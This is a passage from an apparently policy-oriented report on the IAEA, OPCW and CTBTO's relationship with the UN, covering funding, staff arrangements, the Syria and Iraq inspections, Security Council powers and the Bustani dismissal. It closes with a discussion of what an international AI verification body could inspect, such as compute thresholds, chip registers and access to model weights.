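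The Committee had a similar argument about technical assistance, meaning the experts and equipment that the Agency would send to poorer countries. The UN draft encouraged the Agency to work through the UN's existing services. Hammarskjöld supported this because he considered the spread of separate administrative units one of the greatest weaknesses of international organizations. Kotschnig, also of the American delegation, objected that technical assistance would be the Agency's main activity and that an office thousands of miles away could not easily run it. Under the compromise, the UN offers its services "for use as requested" and the Agency need only consider using them.

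The UN also kept the right to be told what a formal agreement between the Agency and another intergovernmental organization will cover before the Agency concludes it. The Preparatory Commission had left out this advance notice, but Hill, the UN official, said that the UN had never intervened after receiving one. The agreements of 2000 do not require such notice.

### How the Assembly has used the budget clause

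The Assembly has used the clause, though gently. For decades its Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a small group of experts, examined the IAEA's budget along with those of the specialized agencies. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were exempt because their agreements do not require them to send their budgets.

ACABQ's *Administrative Budgets of the Agencies* (1967) covers the IAEA in about four pages. The committee discussed the 1968 budget with a representative of the Director General. It recorded that gross spending would rise by about 10 per cent, to $11.7 million, and that the Agency was creating 55 new posts. It also noted that governments had pledged only 66 per cent of the $2 million the Agency wanted in voluntary contributions. The committee did not ask the Agency to change any of its figures.

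The same report does record one change that the Agency made on UN advice. In 1966 the Agency had taken money from its working capital fund, a cash reserve, to cover a rise in staff pay. It stopped doing this to comply with the recommendations of a committee of experts on the finances of the UN and the specialized agencies, and for 1968 it budgeted for a likely rise in advance. The advice came from a separate inquiry, not from ACABQ's review of the Agency's budget.

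The Assembly usually passed ACABQ's comments on without adding instructions. It adopted a resolution on the subject, *Administrative budgets for 1962 of the specialized agencies*, as early as December 1961. A 1983 General Assembly draft, *Administrative and budgetary co-ordination of the United Nations with the specialized agencies*, notes ACABQ's report "with appreciation" and refers it to the organizations concerned.

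Even this review has declined. ACABQ's annual reports included the agencies' financial statistics until 1991, according to the series that now publishes them, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system*. The UN General Assembly recorded that its budget committee had one of these statistical reports before it when discussing the subject in 2010. ACABQ's formal duties still include examining the specialized agencies' administrative budgets, according to the United Nations' *About the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ)*.

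Governments now argue in Vienna about the IAEA's spending. The European Union, for example, used its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) to comment on the draft 2027 budget in the Agency's own Programme and Budget Committee. Bernardes's fear for the Agency's autonomy has therefore not come true, but the clause remains in force and a hostile majority in the Assembly could invoke it.

### Staff, pensions and travel documents

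The staff clauses tie the IAEA to the UN more firmly than the budget clause does. The Agency belongs to the UN common system, as the IAEA's *Report of the Director General on the Agency's Financial Statements* notes. The system is a shared set of rules on pay and conditions, and the General Assembly approves its main salary scales. The Assembly can therefore raise the Agency's wage bill, although it cannot change the budget that covers it.

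The Agency joined the UN's pension fund on 1 October 1958. Under the accession agreement, it must pay its contributions immediately after staff salaries and before other debts. In 1963 it also accepted that the UN's Administrative Tribunal would decide its staff's complaints about the fund's rules. The tribunal's judgments are final and the Agency must carry them out, according to the text published by the IAEA.

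These arrangements limit the Agency's freedom, but they let an inspector move between the Agency and the UN without losing pension rights, and shared pay scales keep the organizations from outbidding one another for staff. A small new body would also find it hard to run a sound pension fund of its own.

The later agreements, with the OPCW and the test-ban commission, leave open whether the organization joins the UN pension fund. The OPCW has its own provident fund, which pays staff their accumulated savings when they leave. This suits an organization that normally employs people for no more than seven years. The test-ban commission also limits how long most of its staff may serve, but joined the UN pension fund in 2019.

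All three bodies use the UN laissez-passer. It shows that an inspector is travelling as an international official, which helps when the host government has poor relations with the inspector's own country. It does not replace a visa where one is required, and immunity from arrest has to come from a treaty or an agreement with the host. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires members to issue inspectors with visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of their names.

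The laissez-passer does create some dependence, because the UN issues it. Under the 1958 arrangement in the IAEA's collection, the Agency applies to the UN's Geneva office, or to New York in urgent cases, with a form and three photographs for each official. Either side can end the arrangement with six months' notice. The Agency could probably print its own travel documents in that time, but it might not be able to persuade more than a hundred governments to accept them.

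The test-ban commission buys other help from the UN. In December 2000 it agreed that country offices of the UN Development Programme could clear its equipment through customs, store and deliver it, and arrange transport for its staff. The CTBTO's *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* lets the commission decide what it needs and requires it to pay the full cost, including a share of overheads. The commission can cancel with three months' notice. For a body with stations in remote places, this is much cheaper than opening offices there, and it gives the UN no say in the monitoring.

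### Who pays for the three bodies

Most of the money for the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO comes from their own members, in compulsory shares called assessed contributions. The figures for 2023 are from the 2024 report in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's statistical series.

| 2023, in millions of US dollars | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved regular budget | 460.5 | 84.3 | 216.0 |
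| Total revenue | 819.3 | 83.3 | 150.5 |
| Assessed contributions | 460.5 (56%) | 68.4 (82%) | 132.3 (88%) |
| Voluntary contributions for a set purpose | 325.1 (40%) | 12.1 (15%) | 8.3 (6%) |
| Voluntary contributions from UN organizations | None | None | None |

The test-ban commission's budget is larger than its revenue because it includes money carried over from earlier years. In 2022 UN organizations gave the IAEA $183,000 and the OPCW $151,000, which is too little to buy influence. In 2023 the European Commission gave $9.4 million to the IAEA, $3.6 million to the OPCW and $3.2 million to the test-ban commission.

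The IAEA depends much more on its donors than on the UN. Two-fifths of its revenue in 2023 came from contributions that donors had earmarked for particular purposes and need not renew. The proportions have changed little since. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* puts the regular operating budget at €436.1 million, or 57 per cent of the total, with another €6 million for capital investment.

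The UN itself is short of cash because some governments pay their contributions late or not at all. In March 2025 Guterres began UN80, a programme of savings and reorganization. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reported that the Assembly then approved a UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, which largely followed his proposal to cut spending by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent. Those cuts apply to the UN Secretariat. The Assembly could not have made them at the IAEA, the OPCW or the test-ban commission, because each body's members set its budget.

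The shortage can still affect the three bodies indirectly. The IAEA and the test-ban commission share the Vienna International Centre with several UN offices, and if those offices give up space or staff, the remaining tenants may have to pay more for common services. The three bodies also rely on many of the governments that are behind on their UN payments. The IAEA took its members' financial difficulties, and its own, into account when it wrote its current programme. Its *2026–2027 Programme and Budget* lists €4.4 million in savings that the Agency is putting back into its work, and some activities have no regular funding. A separate budget protects a body from the UN's cuts but not from governments that want to spend less on international organizations generally.

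### Placing inspectors at the Secretary-General's disposal

Article II(2)(c) of the OPCW agreement gives the UN its strongest claim on the staff of any of the three bodies. It applies to alleged uses of chemical weapons that involve a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention or occur in territory that no member controls. The OPCW must then cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and, "if so requested", place its resources at his disposal.

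The clause fills a gap for both the OPCW and the United Nations. The OPCW has trained inspectors but no right to enter a state that has not joined the Convention. The Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks anywhere, without a Security Council vote, under a procedure that the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Council endorsed in 1988. However, he has no inspectors, only lists of experts and laboratories that governments have offered.

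The agreement gives the OPCW's Executive Council no right to refuse such a request. This fits poorly with the word "independent" in Article I, but the UN did not impose the duty. The OPCW's members had already accepted it in the Convention's Verification Annex, before the agreement existed.

The article does not cover practical matters, such as who commands the inspectors. The two organizations agreed on working rules in a supplementary arrangement in September 2012. Two months earlier, Syria, which was then outside the Convention, had acknowledged that it had chemical weapons.

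The United Nations and the OPCW had to use the arrangement within six months. On 19 March 2013 a suspected chemical attack killed about 20 people at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. The Syrian government blamed rebels and asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate. Ban appointed the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead the inquiry. The OPCW supplied nine experts and the World Health Organization three.

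The experts were soon ready, but Syria kept them waiting because it wanted them to investigate only Khan al-Asal. Britain and France had reported other attacks, which they blamed on the government. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, after Syria agreed to let it visit three sites. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an opposition-held suburban area a few miles from the team's hotel.

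Ban told the team to investigate Ghouta first, and Syria agreed on 25 August. Snipers fired on the leading car the next day, but the inspectors replaced it and went back. They interviewed survivors, measured rocket parts and took blood and soil samples, which went to OPCW-approved laboratories. On 16 September Ban published their finding of "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. The final report in December examined seven alleged attacks and found signs of chemical weapons in five.

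The arrangement quickly gave the Secretary-General a competent team, and the OPCW's methods made the laboratory results hard to dismiss. But it could not guarantee the team access, and Syria's terms caused the five-month delay.

The inspectors lent by the OPCW also had to work within the UN's mandate. Secretary-General Ban had asked the team to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them, and the OPCW's own organs had no say in that limit. The inspectors reported to Sellström and Ban. But without the UN's request, they would not have been in Syria.

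### The joint mission in Syria

After the Ghouta attack, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September 2013 it instead agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria also joined the Convention, which took effect there on 14 October. The OPCW now had its own rights in Syria, so Article II(2)(c) was no longer the main basis for the work.

The OPCW's Executive Council adopted the timetable on 27 September, and the Security Council made it binding a few hours later in Resolution 2118. The order mattered because it left the technical decisions to the OPCW's members, while the Security Council bound Syria under the UN Charter, which the OPCW could not do. The first inspectors arrived on 1 October. Two weeks later the two organizations formed a joint mission of about 100 people under Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official who answered to both the Secretary-General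 and the OPCW's Director-General.

The mission divided the work by skill. OPCW inspectors checked Syria's declarations and watched Syrian staff destroy production equipment. The UN provided security, transport and communications, and dealt with the government and the armed groups along the roads to the port of Latakia. The OPCW had never worked in a war zone and had no armoured vehicles or security staff of its own for the task.

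Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried most of them away, and the last load left on 23 June 2014, about four months late. The United States neutralized the most dangerous ones, about 600 tonnes, aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. Inspectors have since found weapons that Syria never declared, so the mission did not remove the whole programme.

The OPCW could not have paid for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons from its regular budget, then about €70 million a year. Governments gave about €50 million to a trust fund for destroying them, and several also lent ships, escorts or disposal plants. Neither the relationship agreement nor Resolution 2118 would have obliged the UN to pay the difference if governments had given less, since Article XII of the agreement leaves costs to separate arrangements.

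The mission closed on 30 September 2014. The OPCW continued alone with the remaining tasks and hired the UN Office for Project Services to support its staff in Syria. The later investigations into who was responsible for attacks followed different rules.

### The IAEA in Iraq and Iran

Article IX requires the IAEA to give the Security Council "assistance" as well as information, but it does not mention money. The Council has called on the Agency for two large pieces of work, which were funded quite differently.

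In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General in Resolution 687 to inspect Iraq's nuclear facilities and to remove or destroy anything Iraq could use to make a nuclear weapon. The resolution gave the Agency much stronger powers than its safeguards agreement with Iraq did, and its inspectors soon uncovered a secret enrichment programme that ordinary safeguards had missed. By February 1994 the Agency had removed the last of Iraq's weapons-usable uranium.

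The Agency did not have full control of the work. Under the resolution, the UN Special Commission, which dealt with Iraq's other weapons, could name additional sites for the Agency to inspect. The Commission also provided aircraft and other support.

The Security Council decided in June 1991 that Iraq would pay the full cost of the weapons inspections. Iraq did not pay willingly, so at first the inspections relied on contributions from governments and on frozen Iraqi assets. From late 1996, 0.8 per cent of the proceeds from oil that Iraq sold under UN supervision funded them. Those sales totalled about $64 billion by 2003, so that share would be worth roughly $500 million, most of it for the Special Commission and its successor rather than the IAEA.

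Secure funding also made it possible to hire more independent staff. The Special Commission had relied heavily on experts lent and paid by governments, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used its operations to spy on Iraq. The commission's successor employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from the oil money. After inspections resumed in November 2002, the IAEA's teams carried out 218 at 141 sites in a little over three months.

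The Security Council relied on voluntary funding for the IAEA's work in Iran. Resolution 2231 of July 2015 asked the IAEA's Director General to verify Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal, such as its limits on enrichment, for as long as they lasted. The resolution did not require Iran to pay for this work, and the Council provided no money. The IAEA's Board authorized the work in August "subject to the availability of funds".

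The Agency was already monitoring an interim agreement with Iran at a cost of about €800,000 a month, and Director General Yukiya Amano warned that contributions for this work would run out by the end of September. Governments gave more, and the monitoring continued. Amano estimated that verifying the full deal, including the wider inspections Iran had agreed to, would cost €9.2 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered all of this cost at first, and the Agency later moved part of it into the regular budget.

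That was less than 3 per cent of the regular budget, so the Agency's members could easily have paid for it from the start. Many did not want to, because they had no part in the deal and feared that safeguards would take money from the technical assistance they received. The governments that had negotiated the deal had the strongest reason to pay. But this meant that a few states with a direct interest in the findings funded the inspectors and could have weakened the monitoring by stopping their contributions.

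The Iraqi method avoided that risk, but the Council could use it only because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions that covered its oil. It would be hard to repeat against a state backed by a permanent member. For work like that in Iran, a body can protect itself as the Board did in 2015, by agreeing to the work only if funds are available, although the clause that allows the Council to ask for help does not clearly give the body that right.

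## Acting alone when the Security Council is divided or a powerful member objects

A technical body's freedom to refuse work that the Security Council wants done depends partly on whether the Council can give it orders. The body's own powers matter more when the Council cannot agree, as the OPCW found in Syria.

### Does a Security Council decision bind an organization?

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Only states can be members, so the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban commission never made that promise. Article 48(2) deals with the gap indirectly by requiring member states to carry out the Council's decisions both themselves and "through their action in the appropriate international agencies of which they are members". If the Council banned nuclear exports to a country, a government on the IAEA Board would have to oppose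 sending the same goods there through the Agency.

The United States wanted the IAEA to acknowledge this. Under the fourth point of the American paper that the United Nations issued in March 1956, the Agency would "have due regard to" its members' obligations under Article 48(2). The World Bank had accepted a similar clause in 1947. Neither the final IAEA agreement nor the agreements of 2000 include one. Article 48(2) binds the governments anyway, which limits the effect of the omission.

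Some lawyers go further and argue that the Council's decisions bind organizations directly. Governments, they say, cannot give an organization more freedom than they have themselves. If every UN member must stop supplying a country, they should not be able to set up an organization to deliver the supplies instead. The Council has sometimes acted on this view. When it imposed sanctions on Libya in Resolution 748 (1992), it called on "all international organizations" to comply, whatever other agreements they had made.

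The opposing argument starts from the rule that a treaty binds only those who have joined it. In a 1980 opinion about the World Health Organization, the World Court said that international organizations are bound by general international law, their own constitutions and the treaties to which they are parties. None of the three technical bodies is a party to the Charter. Article 48(2) would also have little purpose if the Security Council could instruct the agencies directly. A United Nations record of practice under Article 48 cites the Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which treated the article as one source of the binding force of enforcement decisions. But the Council had asked the Court only about the consequences for states, so the opinion does not settle whether those decisions bind organizations.

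The European Union is not a UN member either, and its courts have had to deal with the problem. In 2005 a lower court held that the European Community had to apply the Council's sanctions because its own founding treaty required it to, not because the Charter bound it. In 2008 the higher court annulled the Community's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's sanctions list, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The court did not review the Council's resolution itself, but it refused to let the resolution override the Community's own law.

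The Charter's text better supports the argument that Security Council decisions do not directly bind the IAEA. This would matter mainly if a majority on the IAEA Board voted against what the Council had decided. Those governments would be breaking the Charter, but the Board's decision could still be valid under the IAEA's Statute.

The dispute concerns only decisions that the Council has adopted. A vetoed draft resolution binds nobody, so it does not prohibit a technical body from doing the work the draft would have authorized.

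### How the IAEA carried out a Council decision

In December 2006, the UN Security Council came as close as it ever has to giving the IAEA an order. Its *Resolution 1737 (2006)* imposed sanctions on Iran and limited what the Agency could do there. The Council "decides" that the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran "shall only be" for food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for work on light-water reactors.

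Director General Mohamed ElBaradei said that the Agency would comply, but his staff were careful in explaining why. His report to the Board, the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007), quotes Article 48(2) and the clause of the relationship agreement that requires the Agency to consider UN resolutions. It then asks the Board to agree with the secretariat's understanding of the actions required of the Agency "by Member States". On this reading, the Council had bound the governments, which were in turn instructing the Agency.

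The secretariat had to review 55 projects in which Iran took part or could take part. It cleared 33, including tests for foot-and-mouth disease, a study of the groundwater around Tehran and safety work at the Bushehr power plant. It stopped ten, including projects to plan future nuclear power stations and to treat cable and wire with radiation. The remaining 12 mixed permitted and forbidden purposes, so staff would examine each activity separately.

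The Board concurred in March 2007. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 31 December 2007 from the Chairman* (2007) records that 22 projects "would be suspended", which must include the 12 mixed ones. By August the Agency had allowed six further requests for technical cooperation and turned down five.

The Board kept its formal right to decide, but in practice it had little choice. Within four days of the resolution, ElBaradei had promised to limit cooperation until the Board met, and by February his staff had put fellowships and 15 purchases or shipments on hold. All 15 members of the Council had voted for the resolution, so the Board was unlikely to go against it. The case is weak evidence of what would happen if the Council and the Board had different majorities.

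### What each body can do by itself

| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a correction | Board calls on the state to remedy the breach | Executive Council asks the state to act by a set date | No power |
| Withdraw benefits | Board may curtail assistance and ask for materials and equipment back | Conference may restrict the state's rights and privileges | No power |
| Suspend membership rights | General Conference, for persistent violations | Conference, if the state ignores a request to correct the problem | Only the vote, for unpaid contributions |
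| Involve other members | Board may direct members to curtail assistance they provide | Conference may recommend collective measures if the damage is serious | No power |

The IAEA can use these powers without waiting for the Security Council. Under Article III of the IAEA Statute, the Agency must notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence and "may also take the measures open to it". The General Conference can suspend a member by two-thirds of the votes cast if the Board recommends it.

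The Agency's penalties work best against states that want its help. In June 1994 the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which was blocking inspections. North Korea left the Agency three days later. Iran lost some assistance projects in 2007 but continued to enrich uranium, because that work did not depend on IAEA assistance.

A powerful member that objects to a penalty can also withhold its money and participation from the Agency. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. The IAEA General Conference then cut off assistance to Israel, and in September 1982 it narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out. The United States stopped taking part in the Agency's work and withheld money for several months, until it was assured that Israel was still a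 full member.

The OPCW's Conference can recommend that members act together against a violator, for example by refusing to sell it certain chemicals. This is the closest any of the three bodies comes to imposing sanctions, but each government decides whether to adopt the measures. In November 2023, the Conference recommended controls on transfers of chemicals and related equipment to Syria.

### The joint investigation in Syria, 2015 to 2017

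Neither the 2013 inspectors nor the OPCW's fact-finding mission could name those responsible for chemical attacks, so on 7 August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for one year. The UN Secretary-General chose its three leaders in consultation with the OPCW's Director-General, and two of them oversaw the political work and the investigations.

The mechanism investigated only cases in which the OPCW mission had already found that someone had used, or probably used, a chemical weapon. It looked for evidence of who had done it, such as flight records, weapon fragments and witness accounts. In 2016 it found that Syrian government forces had carried out three chlorine attacks and that Islamic State had used mustard agent in one. The Council extended its mandate for another year in November 2016.

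Council members stopped agreeing on the facts once these implicated the government. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the mechanism's findings. On 4 April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the mechanism began to investigate.

Its mandate was due to expire in November. The Council voted on renewal three times:

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
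|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One more year, in an American draft | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November | 30 days, in a Japanese draft | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia vetoed all three proposals, and Bolivia also voted against them. Russia said on 24 October that it wanted to see the report on Khan Shaykhun before deciding. The report came out two days later and held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then argued that the investigation was unprofessional because investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples at the air base from which the aircraft allegedly flew. Only four members voted for Russia's own draft, which would have extended the investigators' mandate but required them to reconsider their findings.

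Russia's objection about the samples was fair, though nobody went to Khan Shaykhun because travelling there was dangerous. The investigators had also found the same impurities in the sarin and in chemicals from Syria's declared stockpile, which is harder to dispute. Whatever the merits of Russia's objection, the joint investigation needed the Council's consent to continue because the Council had created it.

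### The OPCW decides to identify perpetrators itself

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Three days later, 12 Security Council members voted for an American proposal for a new investigation to identify those responsible, but Russia vetoed it. Britain, which had the month before accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, then asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference.

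The Conference met in The Hague in June and approved the British proposal by 82 votes to 24. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for and against, or 71. The Conference instructed the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria where the fact-finding mission had confirmed use or likely use and the joint investigation had not already reported. The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do this. Any other member could ask the OPCW to help identify who had carried out an attack on its territory.

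Russia objected that the decision usurped the Security Council's powers. It argued that the Convention made the OPCW a technical body that could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, while naming the guilty party was a political and legal judgment for the Council. Russia also argued that adding this function required an amendment to the Convention, not just an ordinary vote of the Conference. Any member can block an amendment by voting against it.

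Supporters of the decision relied on the Convention. It authorizes the Conference to take "the necessary measures" to ensure compliance, and members can hardly take measures against an attacker nobody has identified. Its Verification Annex also requires inspectors investigating an alleged use to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The British side could add that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, and that the World Court held in 1962 that this responsibility is not exclusive.

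The OPCW's agreement with the UN supports the second side. In the text approved by the UN General Assembly, the Conference decides on measures against a violator and the Director-General informs the Security Council afterwards. The agreement doesn't require the Conference to get the Council's permission. If the OPCW can penalize a member for a chemical attack without first consulting the Council, it would be odd if it had to consult the Council before finding out whether that member was responsible.

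Russia's argument from the Convention is stronger. Information about a weapon's origin differs from a finding about who used it, and the drafters could have explicitly given inspectors the task of identifying the user. A reasonable lawyer could conclude that the Conference had stretched its powers. But the team cannot convict or punish anyone, so its new function is closer to the fact-finding that the OPCW already did than to the coercive measures that the Charter gives the Council. Russia had also accepted in 2015 that OPCW experts should help to name perpetrators, so its objection was mainly to attribution without the Council's control.

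Russia then disputed the team's funding. In November 2018 the Conference voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included the new team, and rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a group of governments to examine the team's mandate. Neither country could veto the budget. If the team had been in a UN organ, the Council would have had to renew it every year or two, as it had to with the joint investigation.

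In its first report, published in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. The second attack hit a hospital. Syria denied the attacks and refused to let the team into the country, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples collected by others, munition remnants and satellite images. The lack of access gave Russia another reason to dismiss the findings. The Conference had voted to give the team its mandate, but it could not make a state that was prepared to break the Convention let investigators in.

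### Syria's suspension and return

The report led to a penalty. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, provide details of the facilities and munitions connected with the Ltamenah attacks, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. France then proposed, on behalf of 46 countries, that the Conference suspend some of Syria's rights.

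The Conference approved the proposal on 21 April 2021. According to the Oman Observer, 87 countries voted for it, 34 abstained, and 15 voted against it, including Syria, Russia, China and Iran. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, and could no longer stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the OPCW's organs. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed this penalty on a member, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

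Syria remained a party to the Convention and still had to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons. It could still attend meetings and submit documents. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as "largely symbolic" but as sending a political signal. That seems right, since Assad's government did not complete the required measures in the three and a half years before it fell.

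The Convention does not provide for expulsion, and expelling Syria might have been worse, because it would no longer have had to accept the OPCW's inspections. Because Syria was still a member, the new authorities inherited its obligations in December 2024 and could begin cooperating without having to rejoin the Convention.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed everything the Executive Council had demanded. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition and let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) also records that this decision responds to Syria's specific circumstances and sets no precedent.

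The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, according to DW. Three weeks earlier, Syria had added undeclared facilities, materials and munitions to its declaration. But 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open at the end of June, as Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Abdulghany, who directs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, also stresses that the decision does not affect the criminal responsibility of those who ordered or carried out the attacks.

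On the same day, the Executive Council approved a plan to verify the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, and it approved arrangements to inspect storage sites there and in Homs. The OPCW still has its mandate to identify perpetrators, although an Office of Special Missions has coordinated that work since June 2025. The Director-General has estimated that the Syrian work will need about €12.3 million in extra funding in 2027.

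The members returned Syria's rights before it had met the original condition. That is open to criticism, but they had good reasons to reward a government that was opening its predecessor's files, and the inspections continue. The OPCW could impose, loosen and lift the penalty through its own organs. If the Security Council had imposed it, any permanent member could have kept it in place indefinitely by vetoing its removal.

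Russia also faced political consequences inside the OPCW, where it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in November 2023. The Convention reserves seats for regions and gives weight to countries with large chemical industries, but it names no country as a permanent member.

### The removal of José Bustani

In April 2002, sixteen years before it resisted Russia, the OPCW gave way to the United States, and its members dismissed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. They had unanimously reappointed him in May 2000, a year before his first term ended, and that October he had signed the agreement in which the UN recognized the OPCW as "independent".

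The American government accused Bustani of mismanaging the organization's money, being confrontational and seeking inappropriate roles for the OPCW. Bustani said Washington opposed him because he had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the American government was building a case for war. He later said that John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, had come to The Hague and told him to resign within 24 hours.

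The OPCW had serious financial problems in 2001 and 2002, partly because some members, including the United States, paid late. Some governments besides the United States had also lost confidence in the Director-General, José Bustani. His unanimous reappointment makes it hard to believe that mismanagement alone explains the urgency of his removal, but the public record does not prove that Iraq was the decisive reason.

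In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for the resignation of the Director-General, José Bustani. The motion needed 28 votes and received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil voted against.

The two results differed largely because abstentions count against a proposal in the Executive Council but not in the Conference. The dismissal passed easily in the Conference even though fewer than half of the 98 delegations that voted or abstained supported it. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, so governments that disliked the dismissal had reason to fear for the organization's finances if they stopped it.

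Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for the OPCW and many other international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over such a decision. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected that argument and ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It found the reasons for the dismissal too vague and held that Bustani had not had the procedural protection he was owed. The tribunal reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head, and that it could not do so if member states could end the term whenever they liked.

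The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani the pay he would have received until May 2005, along with €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and by then the OPCW had a new Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina. The OPCW had to pay for the unlawful dismissal, and the government that had campaigned for it contributed only its normal share.

The relationship agreement did not protect Bustani. Its article on personnel covers consultation about working conditions and exchanges of staff. It does not cover how members appoint or remove the Director-General, and the IAEA and test-ban commission agreements do not protect the heads of those bodies either. The Convention offered better protection, because it forbids members to try to influence the Director-General in his duties. The IAEA's Statute contains the same promise, but neither treaty sets a penalty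 for breaking it.

A closer link to the UN might not have protected him. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. At the OPCW the United States needed the support of other governments, and 47 voted with it.

In 2005, the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei as IAEA Director General but could not find enough allies. He had contradicted US claims about Iraq before the Security Council two years earlier. Most of the agency's Board supported him, and the European governments then negotiating with Iran had reason to want an experienced Director General. The United States dropped its opposition in June, and the Board reappointed him by consensus.

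## Which terms an AI body should seek and which would make it dependent

The members of the OPCW and the IAEA decided whether Bustani and ElBaradei kept their jobs, and the agreements with the UN made no difference. The founders of an AI body should therefore ask the UN for a fairly short list of terms and put the rest in their own treaty. How much they can safely promise the UN depends on what their inspectors would know.

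### What AI inspectors would know

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues give inspectors two tasks, to check that declared uses of AI chips took place as described and that nobody used large numbers of chips without declaring it. For the first task, inspectors need to establish which models, data and code a developer used, so that they can test them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more specific. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. States would have to give advance notice of runs above 10²² operations and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. Inspectors would get supervised access to all the code and training data, and could ask for copies of the model during training. Each state would also submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s,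 a type of Nvidia AI chip, and update it every 90 days. The register would give the chips' location, number and serial numbers.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents and suggests similar confidential inventories that would include even memory and cooling equipment. If a treaty also restricted AI research, inspectors might have to make sure that automatic filters scan every prompt and answer, a method that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes.

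| Secret | Usual owner | Why inspectors need it | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | AI company | To test what the model can do | A thief could run the model |
| Training code and data | AI company | To check the size and method of a run | Rivals could copy the method, and personal data could get out |
| Prompts and answers | The company's customers | To find forbidden research | Customers would lose privacy and trade secrets |
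| Chip locations | Companies and armed forces | To check that no chips are missing | An attacker could pick targets |
| Chip designs | Chip makers | To rule out tampering with built-in monitoring | Competitors could copy the design |
| Names of informants | Individuals | To follow up reports of cheating | Employers or governments could retaliate |

Chemical inspectors also learn trade secrets, but a thief who steals a chemical process still needs a factory to use it, while one who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips. Chip locations are sensitive too, because, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out, armed forces that see chips as part of their military power will not want another government to know where all those chips are.

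Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that inspectors may eventually be able to check compliance with a rule without seeing the secret information involved. In the earlier report, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, that would run agreed tests on secret files and release only the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead of checking each chip. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board also wants checks that do not undermine confidentiality, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

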